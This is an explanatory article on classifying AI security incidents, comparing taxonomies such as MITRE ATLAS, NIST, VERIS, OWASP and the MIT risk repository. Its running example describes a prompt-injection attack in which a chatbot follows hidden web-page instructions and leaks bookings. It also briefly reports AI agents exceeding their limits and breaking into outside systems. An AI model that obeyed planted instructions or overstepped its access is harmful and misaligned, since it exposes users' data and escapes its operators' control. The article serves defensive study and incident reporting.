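# Classifying AI security incidents by deployment, connection and observable outcome

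## What an AI security incident is and what a taxonomy of incidents does

An AI security incident, in the narrow sense, is an event that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Companies, regulators, researchers and volunteers collect reports of such incidents. Some people sort them by what the attacker did, others by the general type of risk or harm. Incidents can also be classified by deployment (how an organisation had deployed the system), connection (what the system could read and act on) and outcome (what outsiders could see happen). No published standard appears to use exactly these three headings, though existing reporting schemes contain fields related to each.

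### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and ISO/IEC 27000, an international information security standard. The examples use an imaginary airline chatbot that answers questions about fares and looks up bookings.

The chatbot is an AI system under the OECD's definition, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition partly because it separates the system from the model inside it. The language model that writes the chatbot's replies is one part of a system that also includes the booking lookup, the airline's standing instructions and the chat window. An attacker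 may target any of these parts.

Security specialists describe the damage an attack can do using three properties, known as the "CIA triad". Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. It fails when the chatbot shows one passenger's booking to another. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. It fails when the chatbot quotes the wrong fare because someone planted false text on a page it reads. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they want it. It fails when a flood of junk requests freezes the chatbot, even though confidentiality and integrity remain intact.

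For incidents and hazards the usual reference is Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
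- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which takes in financial loss.

"Use" includes deliberate misuse, so the definition applies whether or not anyone meant harm. If the chatbot quotes a wrong fare and a passenger loses money, that is an incident. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, the airline lets the chatbot issue refunds with no upper limit, and nobody has noticed yet. A near miss is closer to an incident than a hazard is, as when the chatbot approves a huge refund for a fraudster and a clerk happens to stop the payment.

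Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors maintain, counts them as incidents. Its definition, reproduced in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers an "alleged harm or near harm event". The stopped refund is therefore a hazard under Perset and Aranda's classification but an incident under the database's definition. The disagreement matters because near misses are useful evidence. Other high-risk industries watch for them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

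A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. A chatbot has one, for example, if it obeys instructions hidden in the web pages it reads. The vulnerability exists even if no one has ever exploited it.

### What turns an incident into a security incident

Bieringer and colleagues add a condition to the OECD definition. The event must both affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to one of the four harms. If a thief reads passengers' bookings through the chatbot, the event meets both conditions. A researcher who uses invented passenger data to show that the same trick would work has found a vulnerability, but no incident has taken place.

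Taken alone, the definition would turn any harmful mistake into a security incident. If integrity means accuracy, every wrong answer is a loss of integrity, and the guidance for coders (the people who assign the labels) does list a wrong result or a bias as an effect on integrity. Bieringer and colleagues clearly do not want the definition to reach that far. They regard events without an attacker as fundamentally different, and their reporting form asks for evidence that somebody targeted the system on purpose. They therefore rely largely on the attacker's intent to separate security incidents from ordinary failures, although the formal definition never mentions intent and it is one of the harder things to establish from outside.

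Vulnerabilities and incidents have a many-to-many relationship. If three airlines buy the same chatbot and thieves exploit its tendency to follow hidden instructions at each of them, there are three incidents but only one vulnerability. If a single theft requires both that weakness and a database account with far too many permissions, there is one incident with two vulnerabilities, and fixing either might have prevented it. Bieringer and colleagues therefore keep separate, linked records of vulnerabilities and incidents, because a single list would count some problems twice and leave out part of others.

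*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a well-known ranking of security risks for language-model applications against a corpus of "incidents". Of the 6,639 records with a usable label, 6,297 are "security incidents" from three public vulnerability databases, and their text consists of advisories and patch notes. Such records show that software had a weakness, but they do not by themselves show that anyone used it against a real victim.

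Counting also depends on what separates one incident from the next. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the AI Incident Database had processed 5,499 reports about 1,366 distinct incidents, because several news stories often cover one event. The database also has a "variant" label for similar events involving the same systems. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments.

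### Target, tool, actor or source

An AI system can play four causal roles in a harmful event. It can be the target of an attack or the attacker's tool. It can be the actor, when an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) does the damage itself. It can also be the source of output that a person then acts on. Three examples in the table come from *When it comes to AI incidents*, an essay on the OECD's website that draws on entries in the AI Incident Database. The actor example comes from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026).

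| Causal role | Example | A security incident for Bieringer and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fraudulent prompts allegedly led an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency | Yes |
| Tool | Fraudsters in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition | Yes, but only because the facial recognition was an AI target too |
| Actor | Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Not on the strength of the agent's conduct alone |
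| Source of output | A UK traffic camera misread text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person | No, since nobody attacked the camera |

The face-swapping case shows that one event can involve more than one role, and in practice people use the phrase "AI security incident" for all four. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts deepfake generation and disinformation, where AI is the tool, in the same "misuse" domain as prompt injection, where it is the target. When the taxonomy's developer applied it to 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the most common failures were unreliable outputs and biases. Those are mostly cases of people relying on bad output, yet they appear under a heading that contains the word "security". When AI is the actor, the owner of a system that an agent has broken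 into will call the break-in a security incident regardless of the definition. Pustozerova and colleagues cover only attacks on agents, but they suggest that their scheme for describing an agent could also be used for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

The share of AI incidents that count as security incidents depends heavily on which causal roles the term covers. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them account for 9.09% of incidents. If each incident has a single label, including AI as a tool could raise the share to 39%, by adding cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.16%) and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (11.75%). Lack of capability or robustness (19.78%) and false or misleading information (11.08%) roughly correspond to unreliable output, and adding them brings the total close to 70%. These sums are rough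 because the categories were not designed to match the causal roles, but the differences are large enough that a reader needs to know which roles a statistic on "AI security incidents" covers in order to interpret it.

### Whether security needs its own reports

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish AI safety, which aims to protect outsiders from the AI system, from AI security, which aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. *When it comes to AI incidents* argues that the two fields therefore need different information. In its example, if a facial recognition camera systematically fails to recognise people with certain features, the people harmed and those who can correct the failure need to know about it. If burglars alter their faces so that a home security camera misses them, the response depends on how easily others could copy the trick, how widely it is known, and which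 other products contain the same component.

Those facts also affect what should be published. Defenders lose little by announcing a vulnerability that attackers already know about, but if hardly anyone knows about it, there is a case for waiting until a fix is ready. Accident reports raise this problem far less often, and according to the essay, demanding attack documentation in human-rights or robotics cases can obscure what matters in those cases.

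The same essay replies that reporting schemes can keep a common core and add security fields that apply only when an attacker may be involved. The common core already exists in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, acknowledges a "basic bifurcation" between safety and security needs but covers both in three parts: a shared framework, a common record based on the OECD's work, and a separate security record. Bieringer and colleagues say that ETSI's standard is based on their taxonomy. ISO is also turning the OECD framework into a standard, and NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation of the working draft, gives the standard's aim as a "minimally sufficient set of data elements".

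The reply seems stronger, mainly because whoever files the first report often does not know whether there was an attacker. Two unconnected forms would require them to decide when they have the least evidence, whereas a common form lets an investigator add the security fields later. But extra fields help only if someone can fill them in. Early readers of the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues found it bureaucratic, with questions about things that reporters do not know or that companies would rather not share. Reporters may also have nobody to send the details to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

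### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning things to them. People want to use one for different purposes. An engineer wants to find every earlier case that resembles the one she is working on. A regulator wants to compare incidents across countries and years, which is the OECD's argument for shared terms in *Name it to tame it*. Researchers want to count incidents. Sometimes a label creates a legal duty, as when an event qualifies as a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act and the provider has to report it.

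A taxonomy has to be most specific when it is used to choose defences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies an attack by how it arrives, what it is for, where it lands and who sends it, because each of these points to a different control. If a thief reached the airline's chatbot with a stolen staff password, the airline should look at its logins. If the thief also put false text into the index of documents that the chatbot searches, the airline should also check what gets into the index. A taxonomy that recorded only the stolen password would not show the need for that second check.

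Because these purposes differ, Sidhu and colleagues worry less about competing taxonomies than about competing definitions. Definitions determine obligations, so inconsistent ones cause friction between jurisdictions. Different taxonomies can help answer different questions about the same event, and a database can use several at once.

### Trees, facets and the tests of a good scheme

The oldest form of taxonomy is a tree, which sorts each incident into narrower and narrower categories until it lands in a single final category. An incident might be classified first as an attack on an AI system, then as an attack through the system's input, and then as hidden instructions in a web page. A tree is easy to read, and its incidents are easy to count because each is in only one final category. Its weakness is that the grouping depends on the order of the divisions. If the first division is by type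 of attack, incidents in hospitals are scattered across the tree.

Facets remove the need to put the questions in order. Each facet is an independent question with its own list of answers, and the coder answers every question for every incident. Four questions with five answers each need only 20 labels but can distinguish 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. A tree would need 625 boxes to draw the same distinctions. The common record in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) largely works this way, with separate fields for type of harm, intentionality, industry, breadth of deployment and level of autonomy. A user can therefore find hospital incidents with one filter, whatever the type of attack.

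Many schemes assign each incident to a single class and code its other attributes separately. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, puts each attack in one of eight primary classes according to its "decisive causal mechanism", and codes target, objective and impact separately. Choosing a single class requires rules for borderline cases. For instance, a hidden backdoor that a trigger activates belongs in the backdoor class even if the agent then misuses a tool. One of the eight classes, attacks on computer-use and coding agents, is named after a kind of system, so an injected instruction that hijacks a coding agent could fit two classes. The person classifying the attack has to decide which mechanism was decisive, and news reports usually don't contain enough detail for that.

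A taxonomy's categories are usually expected not to overlap, to cover every case together, to be applicable from the available evidence, and to stay stable over time. Each requirement is reasonable, but meeting all four is very hard. Broad categories are the easiest way to avoid both overlap and gaps, and Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident taxonomies can do this without becoming too coarse to be informative. Finer categories are more useful to defenders, but applying them requires details of the mechanism that the victim may never have made public. An "other" category guarantees full coverage but gives no information about the incidents placed in it.

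When the technology changes, keeping a taxonomy's categories stable conflicts with covering new incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall into its "other" category. The taxonomy's maintainers could add categories, but new counts would then not be comparable with those of earlier years unless someone recoded the old cases.

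Using facets, with a separate list of answers for each question, eases some of these problems. An event in which AI was both tool and target no longer has to fit in one category, and adding an answer to one list doesn't change the others. But facets also require more questions per incident, and the evidence may not answer them. A scheme with ten facets covers an incident only formally if seven of them are marked "unknown".

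## Classifying by what the attacker did

Suppose a thief hides instructions in a web page that an airline's chatbot reads. The chatbot follows them and sends him passengers' bookings, which he sells. One way to classify this incident is by who carried out the attack, what he did, which weakness he used and what he was after. Computer security specialists had schemes like this long before anyone attacked a language model, and several AI schemes borrow from them.

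### The older schemes for computer incidents

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, a 1998 report by John Howard and Thomas Longstaff for Sandia National Laboratories, divides an incident into seven parts, each with its own list of categories.

| Part | Some of the possible answers | The booking theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hacker, spy, professional criminal | Professional criminal |
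| Tool | User command, script or program, toolkit | No exact match; "user command" comes nearest |
| Vulnerability | Design, implementation, configuration | Design |
| Action | Probe, flood, read, copy, modify, delete | Copy |
| Target | Account, data, computer, network | Data |
| Unauthorised result | Disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service | Disclosure of information |
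| Objective | Financial gain, political gain, damage | Financial gain |

An "event" is an action directed at a target. An "attack" is an event plus a tool, a vulnerability and an unauthorised result, and an "incident" is one or more attacks together with an attacker and an objective. The lists are dated, since nothing under "tool" covers text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. But the seven questions still work, and a longer list of tools would fill that gap.

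VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, which uses it for its annual report on data breaches. Its four main headings are the actor, the action, the asset affected, and the attribute compromised (confidentiality, integrity or availability). For the booking theft, these would be an external actor, hacking, the server behind the chatbot, and confidentiality. VERIS also counts "error" as a kind of action, so it can describe an employee who emails the same bookings to the wrong address.

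Both schemes record the attacker's act separately from its result, so someone who knows only that bookings leaked can fill in the target and the result and leave the rest blank.

### How MITRE ATLAS works

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a page by the training company CyberDefenders, it began as a threat matrix in 2020, which MITRE relaunched under the present name in 2021. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

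ATLAS has three main kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as getting into the system or getting data out. A technique is a method for achieving that, and many techniques divide further into sub-techniques. On the website the tactics form the columns of a matrix, with the techniques listed underneath. A case study retells one attack as a series of steps and gives each step a tactic and a technique. The booking theft might look like this:

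1. Discovery: the thief finds out which tools the chatbot can use.
2. Execution: he plants instructions where the chatbot will read them, a technique called prompt injection.
3. Exfiltration: the chatbot sends the bookings out through one of its own tools.

The links run in both directions. Each technique's page shows examples taken from the steps of the case studies (MITRE, 2021), so a defender who looks up a technique finds the attacks in which it appeared.

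Classifying an incident with ATLAS produces a sequence of techniques, and ATLAS has no rule for reducing that sequence to a single label. The theft above would count once under each of three techniques, so the technique counts add up to more than the number of incidents. ATLAS also separates act from result less cleanly than Howard and Longstaff did. It lists exfiltration and impact as tactics, so part of what their scheme records as a result appears in ATLAS as the attacker's last step.

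The catalogue grows fast. MITRE counted 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 84 techniques as of November 2025. EC-Council, a training body, more recently gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though the 170 probably includes sub-techniques. MITRE has moved to monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026).

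MITRE's updates to ATLAS help defenders, but they also keep changing the labels. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and added several techniques for attacks on agents. Datasets that use ATLAS labels should therefore record which release the labels come from.

### How NIST sorts attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the other main reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in an edition of 2025. It covers attacks on AI systems, mostly from the research literature, and describes each by four attributes besides the type of system:

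- the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, to corrupt its output, to extract private information or, with generative AI, to misuse it for something its owner forbids;
- the attacker's capability, meaning what he controls, such as the training data, the model itself, the questions put to it or an outside source that it reads;
- the attacker's knowledge, which runs from "white-box" (he knows everything about the model) through "grey-box" to "black-box" (he sees only what goes in and what comes out);
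- the stage of the lifecycle, meaning whether he attacks during training or after deployment.

The booking thief wants private information, controls an outside source, has black-box knowledge and attacks after deployment. Of these four attributes, capability, meaning what the attacker can control, is probably the most useful to a defender. An attacker who can alter a web page and one who can alter the training data may both make the chatbot leak bookings, but the airline would have to protect different things in each case.

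If coders recorded these attributes as independent facets, the scheme would be close to Howard and Longstaff's. NIST's arrangement looks more like a tree. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) explain in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that NIST divides attacks first by type of system and then by the attacker's goal, so an attack that can serve several goals appears several times. Model poisoning (tampering with the model itself), for example, has three identifiers. They also interpret the separate entries "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" as the same attacks with different goals.

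Kiribuchi and colleagues instead sort attacks by technical method into eleven types, and link each type to its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their tables also show that their catalogue, NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS match poorly. Their prompt injection type, for example, corresponds to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four in ATLAS. The reported share of incidents involving "prompt injection" could therefore change a good deal depending on the catalogue used, even if everyone agreed on the facts of each case.

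### Two classifications from 2026

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to build a classification from the research literature as a whole. They used a language model to extract every attack on a deployed language model from 932 papers, then merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks. Merging took a lot of work because researchers name attacks inconsistently. For example, one well-known attack, an automated search for strings of odd text that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, has 29 names.

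They then arranged the attacks in two independent ways. The first arrangement is a tree with 507 end points, or leaves, for browsing. The other is a matrix of four targets by six techniques. A target is what the attacker is trying to achieve:

- getting past the model's safety training;
- hijacking the system or its tools;
- extracting information;
- disrupting the service.

In this matrix, a technique is the layer of defence that the attack gets around. One technique is disguising a forbidden request so that a filter misses it, and another is hiding instructions in outside data. Iyer and colleagues separate the first two targets by asking whether the attack succeeds through what the model writes or through what it does. If hidden text makes the airline's chatbot write abuse, the attack bypasses safety training. If it makes the chatbot issue a refund, the attack hijacks the system.

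Of the 507 leaves, 377 fall in the row for getting past safety training. This reflects what researchers have studied, and the row's share of distinct attacks has fallen from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while hijacking's share rose from 5% to 16%. No paper in the collection mentioned 106 of the leaves, about a fifth of the tree. Those leaves came from the wider security literature or from reasoning about what an attacker could do, so they are places to look.

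*Agents of Chaos*, the survey that gives each attack on AI agents one primary class, is narrower and was done by hand. It screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 "atomic" attacks. It counts two attacks as different if they work differently, enter by a different route or need a different condition to set them off, but not if they differ only in the attacker's objective or the damage. If the same hidden instruction steals bookings from one airline and issues false refunds at another, the survey counts one attack and records two impacts.

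The survey also records separately where the malicious content enters and what later activates it, which most schemes combine. In 31 of the 34 attacks that poison an agent's memory or document store, nothing happens until the agent retrieves the poisoned item, possibly in a later session. An investigator who looked only at the session where the damage occurred could miss how the attacker got in.

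Some of the survey's patterns follow from its definitions. All 19 backdoor attacks activate when a trigger appears because the class is defined by having a trigger, as *Agents of Chaos* partly acknowledges. The survey's largest class, attacks on tools and their interfaces, has 70 of the 284 attacks. According to the survey, such figures describe the literature, not how often attacks happen in the world.

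### Choosing defences and planning tests

Sorting by technique is most useful to people who have to stop the next attack. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) ranks 333 ATT&CK techniques by how many known attackers use them and how hard they are to detect. A technique goes into the top tier if at least ten attackers use it, or if at least six do and ATT&CK lists no more than two sources of data that would reveal it. Techniques linked to certain vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs exploit also qualify. A hospital with a small security budget can start at the top of that list to decide which logs to collect, which it could not do with a ranking of what to fear most based on harm.

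*Agents of Chaos* matches individual defences to individual attacks on agents. Of 660 such pairs in the literature, researchers had tested only 278, and the defence gave strong protection in only 32 of those. Researchers could not have listed these pairs, or seen that more than half are untested, without a classification by mechanism.

Testers take scenarios from the catalogues. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), which covers attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, recommends chaining several ATLAS techniques and taking the surrounding steps, such as abusing a stolen account, from ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter describe ready-made scripts for imitating such attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

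A matrix can also reveal gaps in testing. Iyer and colleagues placed six public benchmarks for attacks on language models in their matrix and found that together they cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. None of the six tests for disruption of the service, although published attacks of that kind have made models produce 46 times as much text as normal, which the owner pays for. Private test suites may fill some of the gaps.

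Companies have begun to publish their own catalogues. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. A company worried about tampering with messages between its agents can look up that objective and test everything under it. The report also compares existing frameworks, but its ratings should be read with some caution. It gives Cisco's framework full marks on all seven criteria. It also gives MITRE's ATLAS a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for those systems three months before the report appeared in December 2025.

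### Facts that public reports leave out

Someone choosing defences can work from techniques in the abstract, but someone classifying a past incident has to find out which technique the attacker used, and public accounts are often vague about it. For example, an AI trading agent allegedly transferred 55.5 ether after receiving fraudulent prompts. The attacker could have typed the prompts into a public chat, planted them in something the agent read, or entered them through an operator's account with a stolen password. Each possibility would fall under a different technique in ATLAS and a different capability in NIST's taxonomy, and would call for a different defence, even though the agent, the transfer and the amount would be the same.

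Better evidence does not always remove the ambiguity. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) deals with investigators who have detailed records of what a computer did. Even with those records, one technique can serve several tactics, and related techniques often involve the same basic operations, so investigators cannot tie an isolated action to a single technique with certainty. They also need the steps before and after it, which news stories seldom give.

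Coders find it hard to agree on technique even when they have a full technical paper to work from. When Iyer and colleagues had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks, it chose the same target in 94.5% of cases but the same combination of target and technique in only 80.5%, and most of the disagreements were about technique. The two coders of *Agents of Chaos* agreed on the primary class for 79% of the attacks they had both identified and classified. They had more trouble agreeing on which attacks to identify, as one found 280 and the other 251, with only 164 in common. Most incident reports contain much less technical detail than these papers, so coders are unlikely to agree more often on them.

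The AI Incident Database has optional fields for information such as the attacker's intent. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* finds that contributors fill them in inconsistently and that most records contain only basic details such as the date, the system and the parties harmed. Lack of time may explain some of this, but volunteers also can't record an attack's mechanism if it is missing from the news story they are working from.

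### Events without an attacker

A scheme based on attacks can't classify incidents that had no attacker. When a British traffic camera misread a pedestrian's shirt, for example, there was no tactic or technique to record. *Agents of Chaos* excludes ordinary model errors, hallucinations and bias, which is reasonable for a survey of attacks. In a collection that also includes failures, that exclusion leaves many records blank, and someone has to decide which ones before coding begins.

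The AI catalogues omit unintended actions because they are designed to list only what adversaries do. A scheme that classifies actions can include unintended ones too, as VERIS does by listing "error" alongside "hacking". The AI catalogues could add a branch for them, but it would be of little use to the defenders and testers they mainly serve.

AI agents that break into outside systems on their own initiative are more difficult to classify this way. Many of their actions would fit existing techniques well, because scanning a network looks much the same whoever does it. Tactics are harder to assign, because a tactic is the attacker's purpose at that stage, and investigators may disagree about whether the agent had a purpose or what it was. A coder could record the techniques and leave the purpose blank, but ATLAS and ATT&CK organise their techniques by purpose.

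### Research techniques and real attackers

The case studies in ATLAS come from real cases and from demonstrations by testers, according to the review of red-teaming methods. This is more accurate than CyberDefenders' description of them as real attacks on real systems. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three levels of maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. Users can now filter the matrix by these levels, which is worth doing before treating ATLAS as a picture of what attackers do.

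ATT&CK draws on many more observations of real attackers than ATLAS does. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns in the October release, while EC-Council counts 57 case studies in ATLAS. This is partly because people have been attacking ordinary computers for much longer than AI systems. Researchers also seem to have developed attacks on AI faster than attackers have adopted them. Grosse and colleagues (2024), cited by Iyer and colleagues, surveyed 271 industry practitioners and found that researchers often assume attackers have more access to a system than they would in practice.

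*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in its title. Computing gradients means using a model's internal numbers to work out which tiny change to an input would most alter the model's answer, and much of the research literature depends on it. The paper's case studies include phishing pages that got past a detector designed to recognise imitations of well-known brands. The attackers used simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo.

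*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists several malicious files that security firms found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some were in a format that can run a program as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker who uses that format can rely on ordinary malware without understanding the model.

A few case studies and a survey are not enough to estimate how often attackers choose the easy method, and sophisticated attacks may be the ones that go unnoticed. Newer attacks can be easy too. Planting a sentence on a web page takes almost no effort, so prompt injection may turn out to be common for the same reason that phishing is.

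The evidence still gives coders a good reason to use ATT&CK alongside ATLAS, because an attack on an AI system may involve something as ordinary as a stolen password. Moving between the two takes judgement. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* found that MITRE gives explicit cross-references to ATLAS for only 33 of its 333 techniques, and had to infer the other links.

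## Classifying by type of risk or harm

A scheme based on risk or harm can include both attacks and events without an attacker, such as the British traffic camera's mistake. Sidhu and colleagues divide such schemes into those that classify incidents by cause and those that classify them by harm. When the thief stole bookings through the airline's chatbot, the cause was that the model followed text it should have ignored, and the harm was that passengers lost money.

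### Why the incident happened

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of risks that researchers gathered from other people's lists. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, count 1,725 risks in it, from 74 frameworks. Its causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk, and the AI Incident Database applies the same questions to incidents:

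- Entity: was the main cause a human, an AI system or something else?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected result of pursuing some goal, or an unexpected one?
- Timing: did the risk arise before or after deployment?

The booking theft was intentional and happened after deployment, but the entity is harder to choose. The theft involved both the system's own decisions or actions, which MIT's definitions attribute to AI, and improper use of the system, which they attribute to humans.

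The same difficulty may explain why the database attributes so many intentional incidents to AI. An automated process assigned the labels, and it marked 416 of 988 incidents as intentional. It labelled a human as the main cause of only 281 incidents and "other" as the main cause of 8, so at least 127 of the intentional incidents must have been labelled as caused mainly by AI. AI systems are unlikely to have intended harm in that many incidents. In a deepfake fraud, for example, the process may have recorded the AI as the cause but used the fraudster's intent for the intent label.

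Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) requires more technical detail. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for outsiders, who seldom know exactly why a system failed, and describe it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. GMF has three connected lists that cover what the system was for, which technology it used, and which technical fault led to the harm.

One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and the Hebrew translation read "attack them". A coder would work through it in three steps:

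1. The news reports make the goal clear: translation.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses them, the reports and expert knowledge to identify the likely technology. Here it is a neural network.
3. The coder repeats the search with the technology added, and identifies likely faults. Here these are limited training data and a bias in the patterns the model had learned.

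The coder marks each label "known" if nearly certain of it, and "potential" if it is roughly more likely than not to apply (the paper's phrase is "above-average" certainty). The coder also links the label to a passage in the reports and explains the choice. When Pittaras and McGregor tried this on 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were "known" and 51.32% "potential". Each incident received an average of 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for faults.

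About half of the labels were therefore educated guesses, even though the coders were specialists. GMF's best feature is that it marks these guesses, so users can leave them out. Over several rounds, however, the second and third steps could make a single guess look like a pattern. If a coder guesses "limited training data" for one translation failure, the next coder will find that guess when looking for precedents.

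GMF also covers only technical faults. If the airline's chatbot could read every booking because nobody had reviewed its permissions, GMF would not record the missing review. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and they planned to add perspectives from outside engineering.

### What harm it did

The best-known scheme for classifying harm comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It classes harm as tangible if it involves observable injury, loss or damage, and as intangible otherwise. It also separates harm that has occurred, a "harm event", from harm that could reasonably occur, a "harm issue". The airline's chatbot could produce all four combinations.

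| | Has occurred | Could reasonably occur |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible | A thief uses stolen bookings to take passengers' money | The chatbot can issue unlimited refunds, but nobody has noticed |
| Intangible | The chatbot is ruder to passengers with foreign names | A test shows that it would be, before the airline launches it |

Coders then choose a more specific category, such as financial loss, harm to physical health or a violation of human rights. The AI Incident Database's version also records the sector of deployment and the basis on which harm fell unevenly, according to its *List of taxonomies*.

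The second distinction, between actual and potential harm, helps with the disagreement over whether near misses are incidents. If coders mark potential harm as potential, users can include it or leave it out. But the word "reasonably" is hard to apply, because almost any chatbot could eventually cost somebody money, and CSET's two labels don't specify how likely the loss has to be.

MIT's domain taxonomy is the repository's other way of sorting risks. It has seven domains:

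1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The AI Incident Database's copy divides these into 23 subdomains, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24 in a later edition.

This taxonomy classifies incidents partly by harm and partly by the reasons for it, although Sidhu and colleagues group it with the schemes for harm and Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as being about consequences. The most common subdomain in the database, with 253 incidents, is "lack of capability or robustness", which is a reason for harm. A car that hits a cyclist and a translation that gets someone arrested could both fall under it, and the label would not show that one victim was injured and the other detained. Subdomains can also overlap.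 The booking theft fits both subdomains of "privacy and security", which cover leaks of sensitive information and attacks on AI systems.

### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers. In August 2026, it published the third version of its list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking below. The last column, which is not from OWASP, shows what kind of thing each entry describes.

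| Rank | Entry | Meaning | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | Result |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should | Design weakness |
| 4 | Supply chain | Outside models, data or software bring in a weakness | Origin |
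| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model | Attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Nothing limits use, so costs soar or the service stalls | Design weakness |
| 7 | Misinformation | The output is wrong but looks credible | Result |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The system reveals its hidden instructions or other background text | Result |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that the system uses to look things up has flaws | Component |
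| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Design weakness |

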